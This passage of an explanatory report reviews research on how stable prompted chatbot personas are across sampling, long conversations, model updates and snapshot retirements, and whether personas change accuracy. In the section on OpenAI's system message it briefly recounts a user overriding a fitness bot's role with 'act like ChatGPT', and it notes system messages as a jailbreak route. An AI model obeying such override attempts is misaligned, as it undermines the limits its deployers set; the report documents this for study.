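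Tosato and colleagues also tested some prompted personas. A persona with schizophrenia gave more variable answers than the default assistant, while a Buddhist monk persona gave less variable ones. Question order mattered only when earlier answers stayed in the conversation, as they do in a chatbot. A fundraising chatbot may therefore show a slightly different persona to a donor who asks first about dying otters than to one who asks first how to pay.

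The topic of conversation can also affect whether a persona stays the same. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), models played fictional characters and real people, talked about various subjects and then answered a questionnaire about personal values. The researchers checked whether the characters who cared most about a value still did after a conversation on a different subject. GPT-3.5 was among the more stable models, but every model was less stable than people are.

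When prompted personas answer factual questions, the format of the question can matter more than the wording of the persona. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave small open-weight models 41 personas, such as a biologist or a religious person, in 48 combinations of four persona formats, four question formats and three temperatures. Changing the question format generally caused the most instability.

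Even in the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, a persona that answered a question correctly in at least one of the 48 settings answered it correctly in all of them only about 47% of the time. This experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the personas' style changed.

### Waiting days or weeks

Huang and colleagues also retested GPT-3.5 Turbo, again without a persona, every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024. They compared the highest and lowest average for each trait with that trait's overall average. Only one of the ten comparisons was statistically significant, and the largest gap was 0.17 points. A non-significant test doesn't prove that two averages are equal, but the gaps were small even at the extremes. The model snapshot also changed during this period, so the retests covered a model update as well as the passing of time.

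GPT-4 did much worse in a test by Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*. They gave several models the same questionnaires twice, five days apart in June 2024, with no model updates in between. They told each model to "pretend you are a human" but gave it no particular personality, so this was close to a test of the default persona.

The table shows how many of 21 personality and attitude scales had at least fair agreement between the two occasions. The last column gives the two totals for one scale, public self-consciousness, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

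| Model | Scales with at least fair agreement | The two totals, on a scale from 0 to 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 13 and 14 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 0 and 13 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 14 and 17 |

On this scale, kappa was zero for all three models, although GPT-3.5's total barely moved and GPT-4's changed greatly. Kappa can be zero when a model gives nearly every statement the same rating, because chance would then produce just as much agreement. Conversely, GPT-4 averaged 3.67 for conscientiousness both times, even though its answers to the individual statements agreed less than chance would predict. The count of six scales is therefore only a rough guide to how unstable GPT-4 was, although a change from 0 to 13, or the reverse, is too large to dismiss.

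Bodroža and colleagues did not repeat the test on the same day, so GPT-4's answers might have changed just as much after five minutes as they did after five days. Separating the effect of time from random variation in sampling requires several sessions on each occasion.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, used such a design, though with no persona. They gave one fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for nearly three months, at temperature 1. Its average score showed no lasting drift but rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles. These cycles explained about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages. They would explain far less of the variation among single answers, probably around 2%, because most of that variation is chance.

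The researchers suspect that providers lower the quality of responses when their servers are busy, but they could not test this directly. Nobody knows whether a persona's manner follows the same cycles, but anyone comparing an optimistic persona with a pessimistic one should alternate their sessions rather than run one on Monday morning and the other on Saturday night.

### What a lower temperature fixes

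Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the sampling variation, and in Guerra-Solano and Li's experiment it gave the most stable results of the three settings for nearly all models and measures. But changing the question format still changed the results at that temperature. Huang and colleagues and Tosato and colleagues also found variation at temperature zero, which came from changes to the input. Providers can also change how they run a model, even if the user lowers the temperature.

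A temperature of zero can also make a consistency test misleading. If the script is fixed, ten sessions are close to ten copies of one conversation, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the persona will respond to ten different customers. And if the model's most likely reply to "Why should I give?" is out of character, the model will give that reply almost every time.

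## Does the persona last through a conversation?

Prompted personas usually weaken as a conversation goes on, which researchers call persona drift. GPT-3.5's compliance with its system messages fell by 10% over eight rounds, each consisting of one message from each side. When four newer models played students with attention problems, their symptom scores fell by about 70% over 14 replies. None of this research tracked how attitude, authority or reasoning style changed from reply to reply, so it gives only a rough idea of how quickly an optimistic or submissive fundraiser persona would weaken.

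### Why a persona fades

The persona instruction appears once, near the start of the request, and the conversation after it keeps growing. Suppose the instruction for Robin, the river charity's fundraiser, is 50 tokens long, each donor message is 30 tokens and each reply is 70. When the model writes Robin's first reply, the instruction makes up 63% of the request. By the tenth reply it makes up 5%, and Robin's earlier replies make up 64%.

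As a conversation gets longer, each reply depends less on the persona instruction and more on what both sides have already written. This doesn't necessarily weaken the persona. Replies tend to resemble earlier ones, so if a model told to be optimistic has given nine cheerful replies, the tenth is more likely to be cheerful too. But if its third reply drops the optimism, further lapses become more likely.

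The donor's style also matters, because a curt, gloomy reply fits the conversation better after the donor has sent several curt, gloomy messages. Training may also pull the model back towards its default manner once the instruction has less influence.

### Attention to the instruction

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, looked for the cause in attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. (They are a different team from the one behind UPLex.) The attention weights add up to 1, so the share that goes to a system message of *s* tokens is

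π = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

where each α is the weight on one of its tokens. If every token in a conversation of *t* tokens had equal weight, this share would be *s*/*t* and would shrink a little with each new token.

The researchers tracked the share in 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B, looking at one of the model's many attention heads, which calculate attention in parallel. The share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote each reply but dropped sharply between replies. They call this attention decay.

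Their mathematical explanation uses a simplified model that leaves out several parts of a real one. The tokens this model writes stay in roughly the same narrow region of its internal space as the instruction's tokens. A user's messages can add new directions, which compete with the instruction for attention. On this account, the instruction loses influence mainly because of what the user adds, not just because the conversation gets longer.

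Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had shown only that drift and attention decay occur together. They then artificially raised the instruction's share of attention from π to π^*k*, where *k* lies between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 10% becomes 32%. This made LLaMA2-70B-chat follow its system message more closely but somewhat reduced its accuracy on a general knowledge test. The result is consistent with attention decay causing drift but doesn't prove it, because extra attention might strengthen any instruction, whatever made it fade.

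### GPT-3.5 over eight rounds

To measure drift, Li and colleagues had two copies of a model, each with its own system message, talk to each other for eight rounds. They went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a fixed test question and scored the new answer with a short program. For instance, one system message told the model to be very happy, and the test question was about its most disappointing experience. Because the question stayed the same, a change of subject couldn't explain a change in the score.

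In 200 conversations per model, LLaMA2-70B-chat drifted significantly from its instructions. It also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-16k) held to its instructions better, but its adherence still fell by 10%.

The 10% figure is not a good estimate for personas because it averages over five kinds of instruction, including answering in French and remembering facts, and only one kind concerned the chatbot's character. A persona can weaken gradually, which is harder for a program to detect than whether a reply is in French.

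### A single story changed GPT-3.5's answers

Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, studied personas in gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. They used one sentence to define each of two groups of agents, "creative" and "analytical". The creative agents were to be extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience. The analytical agents were to be introverted, antagonistic, unconscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience.

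The second label is misleading because that prompt includes no instruction to use figures, logic or argument. The experiment compares two extreme Big Five profiles and does not test whether GPT-3.5 can keep up an analytical reasoning style.

Each agent filled in a Big Five questionnaire, wrote a personal story of about 800 words and filled in the questionnaire again. In a second version of the experiment, the agent saw a story by an agent from the other group before writing its own. The table shows average questionnaire totals.

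| Trait | Creative, at the start | Analytical, at the start | Analytical, after writing alone | Analytical, after reading a creative story and writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 35 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Agreeableness | 41 | 11 | 21 | 18 |
| Conscientiousness | 37 | 18 | 32 | 26 |
| Neuroticism | 16 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Openness | 47 | 15 | 29 | 22 |

The creative agents' scores hardly moved in either version. The analytical agents' scores on all five traits rose significantly after they had written a single story alone, with three traits rising by more than 2.5 standard deviations. The middle of the conscientiousness scale is 27 (nine statements rated from 1 to 5), so agents told to be unconscientious ended up describing themselves as fairly conscientious.

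A partner's influence can't explain this, because the agents' scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness changed more after writing alone than after reading a creative agent's story. Frisch and Giulianelli therefore describe the analytical agents as inconsistent rather than as adapting to their partners. The scores likely changed because GPT-3.5 wrote a fairly pleasant, orderly story despite the instruction and then answered the questionnaire to match it.

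When the agents wrote alone, a simple classifier could use LIWC word counts from their stories to tell the two groups apart with 98.5% accuracy. The agents often mentioned their own traits in the stories, despite instructions not to, which may have made this easier. After the agents had read a story from the other group, accuracy fell to 66%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The 66% figure may overstate how much of the persona survived. The correlation between extraversion scores and positive emotion words fell from 0.70 when the agents wrote alone to −0.23 after they read a partner's story. The creative agents also began using more words for sadness and other negative emotions, which had been typical of the analytical group. The classifier may therefore have told the groups apart partly by whose story each agent had read.

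The experiment also tested a single, one-sided exchange rather than a conversation. The prompt introduced the partner's story only as the "last response to question", so GPT-3.5 may have treated it as a sample answer to imitate. The experiment shows that other text in the prompt can outweigh a one-sentence persona, but it doesn't show how quickly this happens when a person chats with the model.

### GPT-4o in conversation

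Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, had GPT-4o debate GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B or DeepSeek-67B on 100 topics. They assigned each debater a high or low level of every Big Five trait. Based on their totals, each debate averaged eight or nine short statements, counting both sides.

How well the traits came across depended on the debate partner. Using LIWC, the researchers could identify GPT-4o's assigned agreeableness 68% and 65% of the time in debates with the first two models, but only 52% of the time against DeepSeek. They could identify openness no more than 51% of the time for any model. Models acting as judges often disagreed about extraversion, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among several judges) of at most 0.29.

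Despite its title, the study doesn't measure whether a persona lasts. The researchers scored whole debates without comparing early and late statements, and the published prompt passes on only the opponent's previous argument. If the debaters saw nothing else, the persona instruction was never accompanied by a growing conversation history. Debate may also be a hard setting for personas. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work by Baltaji and colleagues in which instructions encouraging debate made personas less stable.

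In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) let a conversation build up as two copies of a model discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret. The copies answered psychological questionnaires after themes 12, 24 and 36. The table shows how many of 40 scales had no statistically significant change.

| Model | No persona | Outgoing, goal-oriented persona | Sensitive, empathetic persona |
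|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 16 | 10 |

On GPT-4o, a persona made little difference, and most scales changed with or without one. But these counts don't show how large the changes were. The researchers also ran 20 conversations per model without a persona and only 10 for each type of persona. A change of the same size is less likely to reach significance with fewer conversations, so the smaller sample may partly explain Llama's apparent improvement.

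Smaller models seemed more stable, with 23 scales unchanged for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. But they often declined to discuss a theme because they were AIs, so they had less of a character to maintain. The large models invented details about their lives and then had to fit later answers to them.

### Longer conversations and newer models

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more than 100 rounds. The researchers had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and asked the model the same test questions at each one.

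The personas weakened in both types of conversation, and faster when the user wanted help with tasks. The models moved back towards how they behaved with no persona, rather than becoming erratic. By the end, a program that looks for distinctive word patterns found 41% fewer differences between replies with and without a persona. The models also became more likely to refuse harmful requests, as they would have without a persona.

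Even the longest conversation fit within each model's limit, so the instruction was still in the request. Larger models lost less of the persona, contrary to what Choi and colleagues' results might suggest, but even the largest drifted.

If models tend to return to their default, personas close to that default should drift least. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) left out personas with few or no ADHD symptoms because earlier work had found almost no drift in them. It tested student personas with moderate or strong symptoms, played by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models. Each student chatted with a friend about school for 28 messages, 14 from each side. Four models that couldn't see the persona instruction rated the symptoms in every four messages on a scale from 0 to 54.

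In 200 conversations with no reminder of the persona, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, a drop of about 2.8 standard deviations. The score fell by about 2.4 points at each rating after the second, which implies that roughly 8 of the 20 points had already been lost by the eighth message, when the student had replied only four times.

Some of this drop may be realistic rather than drift, since a real student might also describe most of their difficulties at the start and then move on. The study has no human conversations for comparison. But repeating the full persona text slowed the later decline by 35–38%, so the instruction's weakening influence probably caused at least part of the drop.

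Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models kept answering direct questions in line with their personas but showed less of those personas in open conversation. If a developer asks a chatbot at the end of a long session whether it is still an optimist, it may therefore say yes even when its other replies show little optimism.

The subject of the conversation also affects the default persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models as they played hundreds of roles, and found a direction in that activity that separates the default assistant from other characters. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while users' emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings moved them away. This fits the finding that assigned characters fade faster during practical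 tasks, since such tasks seem to move models toward the default assistant.

Coding doesn't always keep the assistant persona stable, though. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations as coding agents in long sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A model's family did not predict how much it drifted, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another.

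### What the ten-turn Delft scripts leave open

Both Delft word-count experiments used ten turns per conversation, long enough for drift to matter, but neither analysed the replies by turn, so their averages could hide a large change. In 2023, GPT-4 used about 20 more positive words per thousand when playing an optimistic fundraiser than when playing a pessimistic one. That gap might have been constant, or it might have shrunk steadily from 30 in the first reply to 10 in the last.

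A regression could check this if it included the turn number:

M = β₀ + β₁(Attitude) + β₂(Turn) + β₃(Attitude × Turn) + ε

If the persona fades, the gap between optimists and pessimists narrows with each turn, so β₃ has the opposite sign to β₁. The 2023 script used a different question each turn, and some questions lead to more optimistic answers than others, which makes the result hard to interpret. The GPT-4o replies from the 2026 study would be more useful, because the researchers typed "tell me more" every time.

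The recognition results also don't show whether the persona lasts through a longer conversation. The 193 people who named the chatbot's traits had talked to it for only three minutes, so their 89% accuracy for attitude was measured near the start of a conversation.

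## Does an instruction that works on one model version work on the next?

An instruction that works on one model version does not reliably work on the next. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 became less responsive to prompts asking it to reason step by step, while OpenAI advertised its new GPT-3.5 Turbo as easier to steer. Neither Delft study tested the same persona prompt on two versions of one model, so the evidence on attitude, authority and reasoning style is indirect.

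### What OpenAI told developers about the system message

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, its first GPT-3.5 chat snapshot for developers, in March 2023. In its documentation, OpenAI warned that the snapshot "does not always pay strong attention to system messages" and promised that future models would do better, according to *The role of system prompts*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Another thread, *System message*, quotes OpenAI as explaining that its models gave much more attention to examples in user messages because it had "trained only on a few system messages".

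One developer in that thread had written a system message telling a fitness assistant to discuss only diets, but the assistant dropped the role when a user told it to act like ChatGPT and tell a story. Other developers suggested putting the instructions in a user message, repeating them or lowering the temperature. Two reported that the model stayed in role once they moved the system message to the end of the request, after the user's latest message. These are anecdotes, but they fit OpenAI's description.

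OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the launch announcement, it said developers could use the system message to set their own style and task instead of using ChatGPT's fixed tone. It also admitted that the model did not keep perfectly to its limits, and that system messages were the easiest way to "jailbreak" it, or get around its restrictions.

In June 2023, OpenAI announced that gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 had "more reliable steerability via the system message". The announcement gave no figures, so developers couldn't tell how large the improvement was. A month later, OpenAI said that most of its metrics had improved but that the new versions might do worse on some tasks. It advised developers who needed consistency to request a dated snapshot by name.

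### How training changes adherence

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that models learn during training to give the system message priority. No code enforces this, so a model can fail to do it.

One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. Each example has a system message *s*, a user message *u* and a good reply made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training adjusts the model to reduce

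loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | s, u, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which means making each token of the good reply more probable, given everything before it. If every example has the same system message, *s* contains no information about which reply is coming, and the model can reach a low loss while ignoring it. Suppose instead that the same question appears with many system messages, with a cheerful reply under one and a gloomy reply under another. The model can then predict the reply well only by using *s*. With "only a few system messages" in their training, OpenAI's early chat models had little reason to learn this.

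Another method trains the model on a better and a worse reply to the same request, making the better one more likely. Mu and colleagues built training data for both methods from 1,850 real system prompts. They had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, list the rules in each prompt and write user messages that either fitted or conflicted with them. One prompt describes Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour who may only quack and act like a duck. Ordering Carlos to speak English conflicts with the prompt, while asking his name does not.

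Conflicts like this are why researchers train models to rank messages by authority. Mu and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues (2024), who trained models to follow an "instruction hierarchy" covering system, user, assistant and tool messages. Such training should help a model playing a pessimistic fundraiser stay pessimistic when a donor tells it to cheer up. It should help much less when the donor types "tell me more", because that message doesn't conflict with the persona.

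The position of an instruction can also matter when no other instruction conflicts with it. Mu and colleagues adapted an existing test by moving its constraints on the reply from the user message to the system message. Models that followed the constraints in one position did not always follow them in the other. A persona that works in a user message may work less well in the system message, and a model update that improves how well it works in one position may make no difference in the other.

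### Why GPT-4 moved more categories than GPT-3.5

In the 2023 Delft study, the personas differed in 4 word categories on GPT-3.5 and 12 on GPT-4. OpenAI's statements suggest this may be because GPT-4 followed instructions better. But GPT-4 may also have used a more varied vocabulary, so that its scores varied more for any reason, including the persona. Some of the gap could also be due to chance.

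Luck probably doesn't explain all twelve of GPT-4's significant categories. A permutation test would give the probability of getting that many by chance, even though LIWC's dictionaries overlap. Researchers would shuffle the persona labels among the conversations thousands of times and count the significant categories after each shuffle. This requires the score of every conversation, which Gu and colleagues' paper does not include.

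The published results allow a rough check on the other two explanations. Both models wrote the same number of replies, so dividing an effect by its standard error shows how large it was relative to the ordinary variation among texts with the same persona. This table shows the attitude effect in standard errors, ignoring its sign. The standard errors are estimated from the significance stars, under the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of the two models.

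| Category | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 2.0 to 2.4 | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| Positive tone | under 2.0 | 6.1 to 8.1 |
| Negative tone | over 2.6 | 2.0 to 2.6 |

For positive words, the instruction had a much larger effect on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, even after allowing for random variation, which supports the idea that GPT-4 followed it better. For negative words, the raw effect was nearly four times as large on GPT-4, but random variation grew at least as much, so the effect was no easier to distinguish from that variation than on GPT-3.5. Better instruction following probably explains much of the gap in attitude between the models, and more variable wording probably explains some of it.

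The snapshots may also matter. Gu and colleagues don't say which ones they used. If they ran the March version of GPT-3.5 with the persona in the system message, they tested a model with the weakness OpenAI had warned about, and part of the apparent difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could have disappeared with the June update to GPT-3.5. Running the eight personas on both GPT-3.5 snapshots would have shown whether it did.

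### What changed between March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, coding, opinion surveys and medical exam questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, which is about chance, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task.

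Other changes also differed between the models. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse. GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys. Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code. A developer who tested the update on only one model or one task could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

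The prime-number result is relevant to personas because it was partly caused by a change in how GPT-4 responded to a prompt. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a workshop paper by the same researchers on two of the tasks, reports that the June version of GPT-4 was less likely than the earlier one to follow an identically worded chain-of-thought prompt, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Chen and colleagues also found evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at following user instructions in general, and they suggest this as a common factor behind many of the changes.

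Chen and colleagues' finding and OpenAI's announcement could both be true, even though the announcement called the June versions of both models "more steerable". The finding concerns user instructions to GPT-4, whereas the announcement's specific claim about system messages concerned GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of the seven tasks measured optimism, dominance or emotional language, so an optimistic fundraiser persona could have behaved the same after the update.

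Any comparison of versions also needs a baseline for sampling variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues reported how often a single version's answers differed between repeated runs, with rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference of a few percent between two versions may therefore reflect only sampling variation, but the fall from 84% to 51% is far too large to be explained that way.

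### Can a model change under the same name?

A provider can redirect an undated model name to a newer version, so the model can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through an undated name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A developer who used that name for a persona might have seen the persona's manner change without editing anything.

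Dated snapshots are supposed to keep a model's behavior from changing. In July 2023, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't make changes that affect a snapshot's outputs.

A developer on OpenAI's forum had chosen the March snapshot for a classification task because the June one seemed to treat system messages as user messages. When the March snapshot also stopped doing the task, the developer accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to keep the snapshot unchanged. The developer described only one task and didn't report how often the model had succeeded before and after, so ordinary sampling variation might explain the failure. The complaint about the June snapshot is equally weak evidence against OpenAI's claim of better steerability. Counting successes in 50 runs each month would have given the developer a much stronger case.

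### Why the GPT-4o study can't extend the comparison

The Delft group's GPT-4o study looks like a natural third point after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its results for reasoning style were much closer to what the researchers had expected. But Genç and colleagues changed the prompt and the model together, which leaves half of the possible combinations untested:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short 2023 prompt | tested | not tested |
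| Long 2026 prompt | not tested | tested |

Both the model and the prompt changed between the two tested combinations, so the difference in results combines the effects of both changes and any interaction between them. GPT-4 might have quoted plenty of figures if instructed to use statistics, and the word "logic" might have had as little effect on GPT-4o as it seems to have had on GPT-4.

Filling in the table would still not be enough, because the donor's lines changed from ten different ones to "tell me more" ten times. A donor who asks how the charity spends its money invites numbers from any fundraiser, whatever its reasoning style. The analysis also changed, from regressions to correlations over eight persona averages.

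The easiest fix would be to run the short prompt on GPT-4o with both scripts and analyse the replies with the 2023 regression. The 2023 paper doesn't print its ten lines, so another team would need to get them from the researchers. Genç and colleagues also don't say which of the three dated GPT-4o snapshots they used. If they used the plain name "gpt-4o", it was most likely the August 2024 snapshot, which a developer's list in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* matches to that name.

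### System prompts on newer models

Newer models still break rules in their system prompts, especially when there are many. Mu and colleagues took the prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules, each telling the model to output certain text under a certain condition. They sent messages that triggered the rules. All five models they tested, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, followed a few rules fairly well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules rose to 20.

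The test was also easy because no user tried to override the rules and the conversations were short. A model that usually follows each rule can still fail to follow all of them when there are many. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of them 59% of the time with 5 rules and 12% of the time with 20. Real prompts in Mu and colleagues' collection had about five rules on average.

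Personas may hold up better than these figures suggest. Mu and colleagues discarded simple role-playing prompts and counted only rules that a reply clearly passes or fails, so "respond only in English" qualified but "respond humorously" did not. Omitting a required phrase is enough to break such a rule, but a reply can still be optimistic overall if one sentence is gloomy.

The long Delft prompt contained both kinds of instruction. Some personas had to speak "apologetically and hesitantly", which a reply can do to a greater or lesser degree, and all of them had to stay under 50 words, which is pass or fail. Adding more exact rules to sharpen a persona could therefore lead to more broken rules even as the overall manner improves. Mu and colleagues didn't test that trade-off.

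Mu and colleagues' results date from early 2025 and may not hold for the models that developers use now. They had already found uneven improvements in the reasoning models of their time, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Companies still don't treat the system message as a guarantee. In guidance current in January 2026, Microsoft called safety system messages effective but "still fallible" and recommended combining them with other safeguards.

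### Styles and custom personas in ChatGPT

People who use ChatGPT directly can choose a ready-made style from a menu instead of writing a persona instruction. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the choices included Friendly, Professional and Cynical. Choosing a style saves work but leaves the details to OpenAI, which can adjust them to suit each new model. As a result, "Cynical" may not sound the same from one model to the next.

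Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with instructions written by their owners, have the opposite problem, because the instructions stay the same while the model changes. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, ChatGPT dropped GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 11 March. Custom GPTs that used a retired model moved automatically to the closest version of GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April, which gave them more time to compare the old and new models.

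Some users felt they had lost a familiar personality. One wrote in the *Deprecation notice* thread that GPT-5.1 was "a proven assistant behavior that newer models have not fully preserved". That is one user's opinion, but it describes the risk well. A newer model can be more capable and still play the same persona differently.

### The 2026 shutdowns and what they mean for replication

In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo in its API on 23 October. On 27 October, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*, an article for the Brazilian site BIT magazine, that OpenAI had withdrawn several old models, including gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo. The article doesn't name gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, but *OpenAI API models*, a page on the independent tracker endoflife.date, lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as ended on 23 October.

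Of those three models, only gpt-4-0613 existed when the first Delft paper appeared in October 2023. Exact replication became impossible two years earlier for the GPT-3.5 half of that experiment than for the GPT-4 half. This table lists the snapshots the Delft group could have used. The GPT-3.5 dates come from the developer's list in the *Deprecation notice* thread, and the others come from OpenAI.

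| Snapshot | Delft study | API shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 2026 | 14 January 2027 (planned) |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 2026 | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

Running the eight personas on a current model would be useful to anyone building a chatbot today, but it would be a poor check on the 2023 findings. If a new model told to be authoritative used more certainty words, where GPT-4 seemed to use fewer, the earlier result could have been a coding error or a chance finding, or the two models could behave differently.

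A team with money may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date, since OpenAI says developers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team. Researchers have until 14 January 2027 to run the missing short-prompt test on GPT-4o through the ordinary API.

The time available for such checks is shrinking. OpenAI kept gpt-4-0613 available for about 40 months, but it plans to shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December 2026, 16 months after release. If a study takes a year from first conversation to publication, other teams may have only four months to repeat it on the same model. Open-weight models avoid this problem because a research group can store a copy of the model with the prompts and settings and run the same experiment years later.

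## Does a persona change the model's reasoning and decisions, or only its wording?

A persona can change what a model decides as well as how it writes, but it rarely makes the model's answers more accurate. Role prompts made GPT-3.5 much more or much less generous with money, and an instruction to be agreeable led GPT-4o to abandon a simulated electric-shock experiment early. But telling a model that it is an expert does not reliably help it answer questions correctly.

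A model can sound analytical without reasoning well. The Delft group's rational GPT-4o fundraisers, for example, used made-up figures. Researchers therefore need questions with right answers to test whether a persona changes reasoning, and choices that a program can record, such as how much money to give away, to test whether it changes decisions.

### Accuracy under 162 personas

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas, including occupations, religions, ideologies and political figures. Each persona was a single sentence, such as "You are an engineer". The models included the January 2024 snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

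Luz de Araujo and Roth also ran each model with no persona and with 30 control personas, which were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it, such as "dependable underling" and "proficient sidekick". If a real persona changes the answers no more than these paraphrases do, the cause is probably the model's sensitivity to wording rather than the character.

The models took three multiple-choice tests while assigned personas. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and BBQ tests for social stereotypes. Results varied more across the real personas than across the control personas on every model and test.

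On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's best persona ("asexual person") scored 38.56 percentage points higher than its worst ("person with fascism ideology"), a difference of about 315 of the 817 questions. Averaged over the three tests, the gap between the best and worst personas was 20.77 points on GPT-3.5 and 4.58 points on GPT-4, the smallest of any model.

These gaps compare the two most extreme personas out of many, so they overstate the effect of a typical persona. But the largest gap is too big to be due to chance, because a score on 817 questions has a standard error of less than 2 points.

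GPT-4's answers therefore depended much less on the persona than GPT-3.5's did, although its wording had changed more in the 2023 Delft experiment. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different snapshots and very different personas. But it makes sense that a more capable model could change its tone while keeping the right answer. The format may matter too, because the models had to reply with just a letter, so a persona could change only the answer.

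A lower score also doesn't always mean worse reasoning. The questions in TruthfulQA are about false beliefs, and a model playing a fascist may choose the answer a fascist would probably give. That answer would be scored as wrong even though it fits the persona.

### Do expert roles help?

Many people write "You are a physics expert" in the hope of getting a better answer. To test whether this works, Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked the personas by their MMLU accuracy, averaged over the seven models. The ranking had 193 places, with 1 as the best, and included the control personas and the setting with no persona.

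| Subject | No persona | Matching experts, on average | Best matching expert | Matching experts on all of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 | 75 |
| Computer science | 22 | 23 | 5 | 60 |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Health | 1 | 59 | 4 | 91 |

Expert personas scored higher in their own subject than on the whole test, so the roles affected the answers in a sensible way. But the models did best on MMLU as a whole with no persona, and in three of the four subjects the average expert persona did no better than the models without one.

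The "best matching expert" column makes expert roles look better than they would in practice, because it shows whichever role scored highest on the test, while a developer has to choose between "doctor" and "physician" beforehand. The ranks also don't show the size of the differences. If many settings scored almost the same, 1st and 59th place could be a fraction of a point apart.

The more recent *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) also found that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions. Experts in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often did. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why you shouldn't ask chatbots to act like an expert*, co-author Lennart Meincke says that people expected personas to help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

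*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports a more mixed picture. Expert personas lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of MMLU. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, long expert personas improved scores in five of eight categories:

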